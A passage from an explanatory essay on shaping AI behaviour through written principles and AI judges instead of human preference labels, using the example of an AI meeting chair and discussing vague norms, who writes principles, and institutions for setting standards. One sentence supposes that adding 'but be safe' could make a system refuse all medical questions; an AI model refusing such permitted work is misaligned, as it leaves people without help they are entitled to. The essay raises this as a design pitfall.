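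Kutasov and colleagues are cautious about how far their results extend. They worked mainly with older and smaller models, don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and say that the methods can't replace well-designed rewards. A more recent assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier finding that some methods carry over better than others, but it suggests that a developer who has written good principles should still test the chair in every kind of meeting it will run.

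### What written principles make easier

The greatest saving is in labels, because an AI judge could supply 100,000 comparisons about interruptions for far less than the $50,000 in the earlier example. The single sentence "Interrupt anybody if there is a fire alarm" also covers every combination of other facts, even if the training data includes no fire alarms. The developer would still want people to label the test meetings, because the judge's own labels can't show that it interprets the principle as the team does.

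Written principles also help when every option is bad. The judge can reject both insults, as a person giving acceptability labels can, rather than only pick the better one. It can also rewrite them politely, so the chair can learn from a remark it might never have produced by itself.

A principle can also describe a pattern over time, such as "Over an hour, everybody who wants to speak should get a comparable chance." The judge, like a human labeller, needs the whole transcript to apply this principle.

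Finally, a team can write down customs that the chair would otherwise have to learn by causing offence. This works for a rule like "We never discuss money before lunch." It works less well for customs that people follow without noticing or would be embarrassed to put in writing, such as never speaking before Ruth. Even a written rule may not be enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 15% of the time on rules about sharing out seats even when it knew them.

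### Who writes the principles, and how does a judge read them?

Replacing labellers with a document doesn't remove disagreement about what is right, because somebody still has to settle it in the text. Claude's constitution was written partly by Anthropic employees such as Joe Carlsmith, who described himself as one of its writers at Yale Law School in March 2026. Critics can at least read the moral position a document takes, which they can't do with 100,000 comparisons. Anthropic also lets anybody reuse the text freely, so another developer could adapt it. But the arguments that Steingrüber and Baum examine about who should set the norms apply to a document's authors as much as to labellers. The chair's four colleagues, for example, have no say in a text that their employer or a distant company wrote.

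People who write rules often avoid a dispute by choosing a vague word. Everybody in a team could agree to "Be respectful", even though Ruth takes it to mean that nobody corrects her in public and Mei takes it to mean that nobody talks over her. The judge then has to decide what the word requires. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. A system that has to "be helpful" could supply the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving answers. The phrase doesn't specify which of these is right, so the system may interpret it differently from one day to the next.

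Adding another principle can make matters worse. If developers respond to a harmful answer by adding "but be safe", the system might start refusing all medical questions. A chair given the principles "Be respectful" and "Keep to time" has no guidance on how many extra minutes to allow for the sake of Omar's dignity. The problem of how to weigh and rank norms comes back, except that the judge now sets the weights case by case without stating them.

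Edelman and colleagues are equally critical of preferences, which record what people chose but not why. Two groups may disagree for reasons of free speech and human dignity, but a ranking makes their dispute look like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues propose representing values together with their justifications. When honesty conflicts with tact, for example, a broader value such as respect for the other person might explain when each should take priority. That would help with correcting Omar's figure, which has to be done both honestly and tactfully. But they acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

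Their claim that plain text can't support reliable moral reasoning may be too strong. Kutasov and colleagues used plain text, and their models became much more reliable when the text included reasons. But they tested cases where the right answer was fairly clear, whereas the exam question is hard because each of the three responses has some merit.

A vague word is also riskier with one AI judge than with many human labellers. People who read "respectful" differently will disagree, and a developer can notice this and ask them why. A single judge may misread the word in the same way in all 100,000 labels, and the developer could mistake that consistency for accuracy. Several different judges would help only if they didn't share the misreading, and models trained on much the same text may well share it.

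Authors can narrow a vague word with examples. Under "Be respectful", they could explain that the chair may correct a wrong figure in public as long as it doesn't comment on the person, but should send a private note if the mistake is embarrassing. Each example settles some cases but makes the document more specific to one community, so the authors have to revise it when that community's customs change.

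Hadfield and colleagues want new institutions to take on this work. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write the standards, publish examples and shared reward models, and answer questions from AI agents as they come up. Democratic procedures, not developers, would determine who takes part. Their objection to fixed rewards is therefore compatible with reward models, provided that a legitimate body keeps the models up to date and agents can get rulings on new cases.

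On a smaller scale, the four colleagues could write the chair's principles themselves, review them every few months, and let the chair ask when it is unsure. Asking would work for the expenses, which can wait for an answer, but not for Omar's budget figure, because asking the meeting whether a correction would embarrass him would itself embarrass him.
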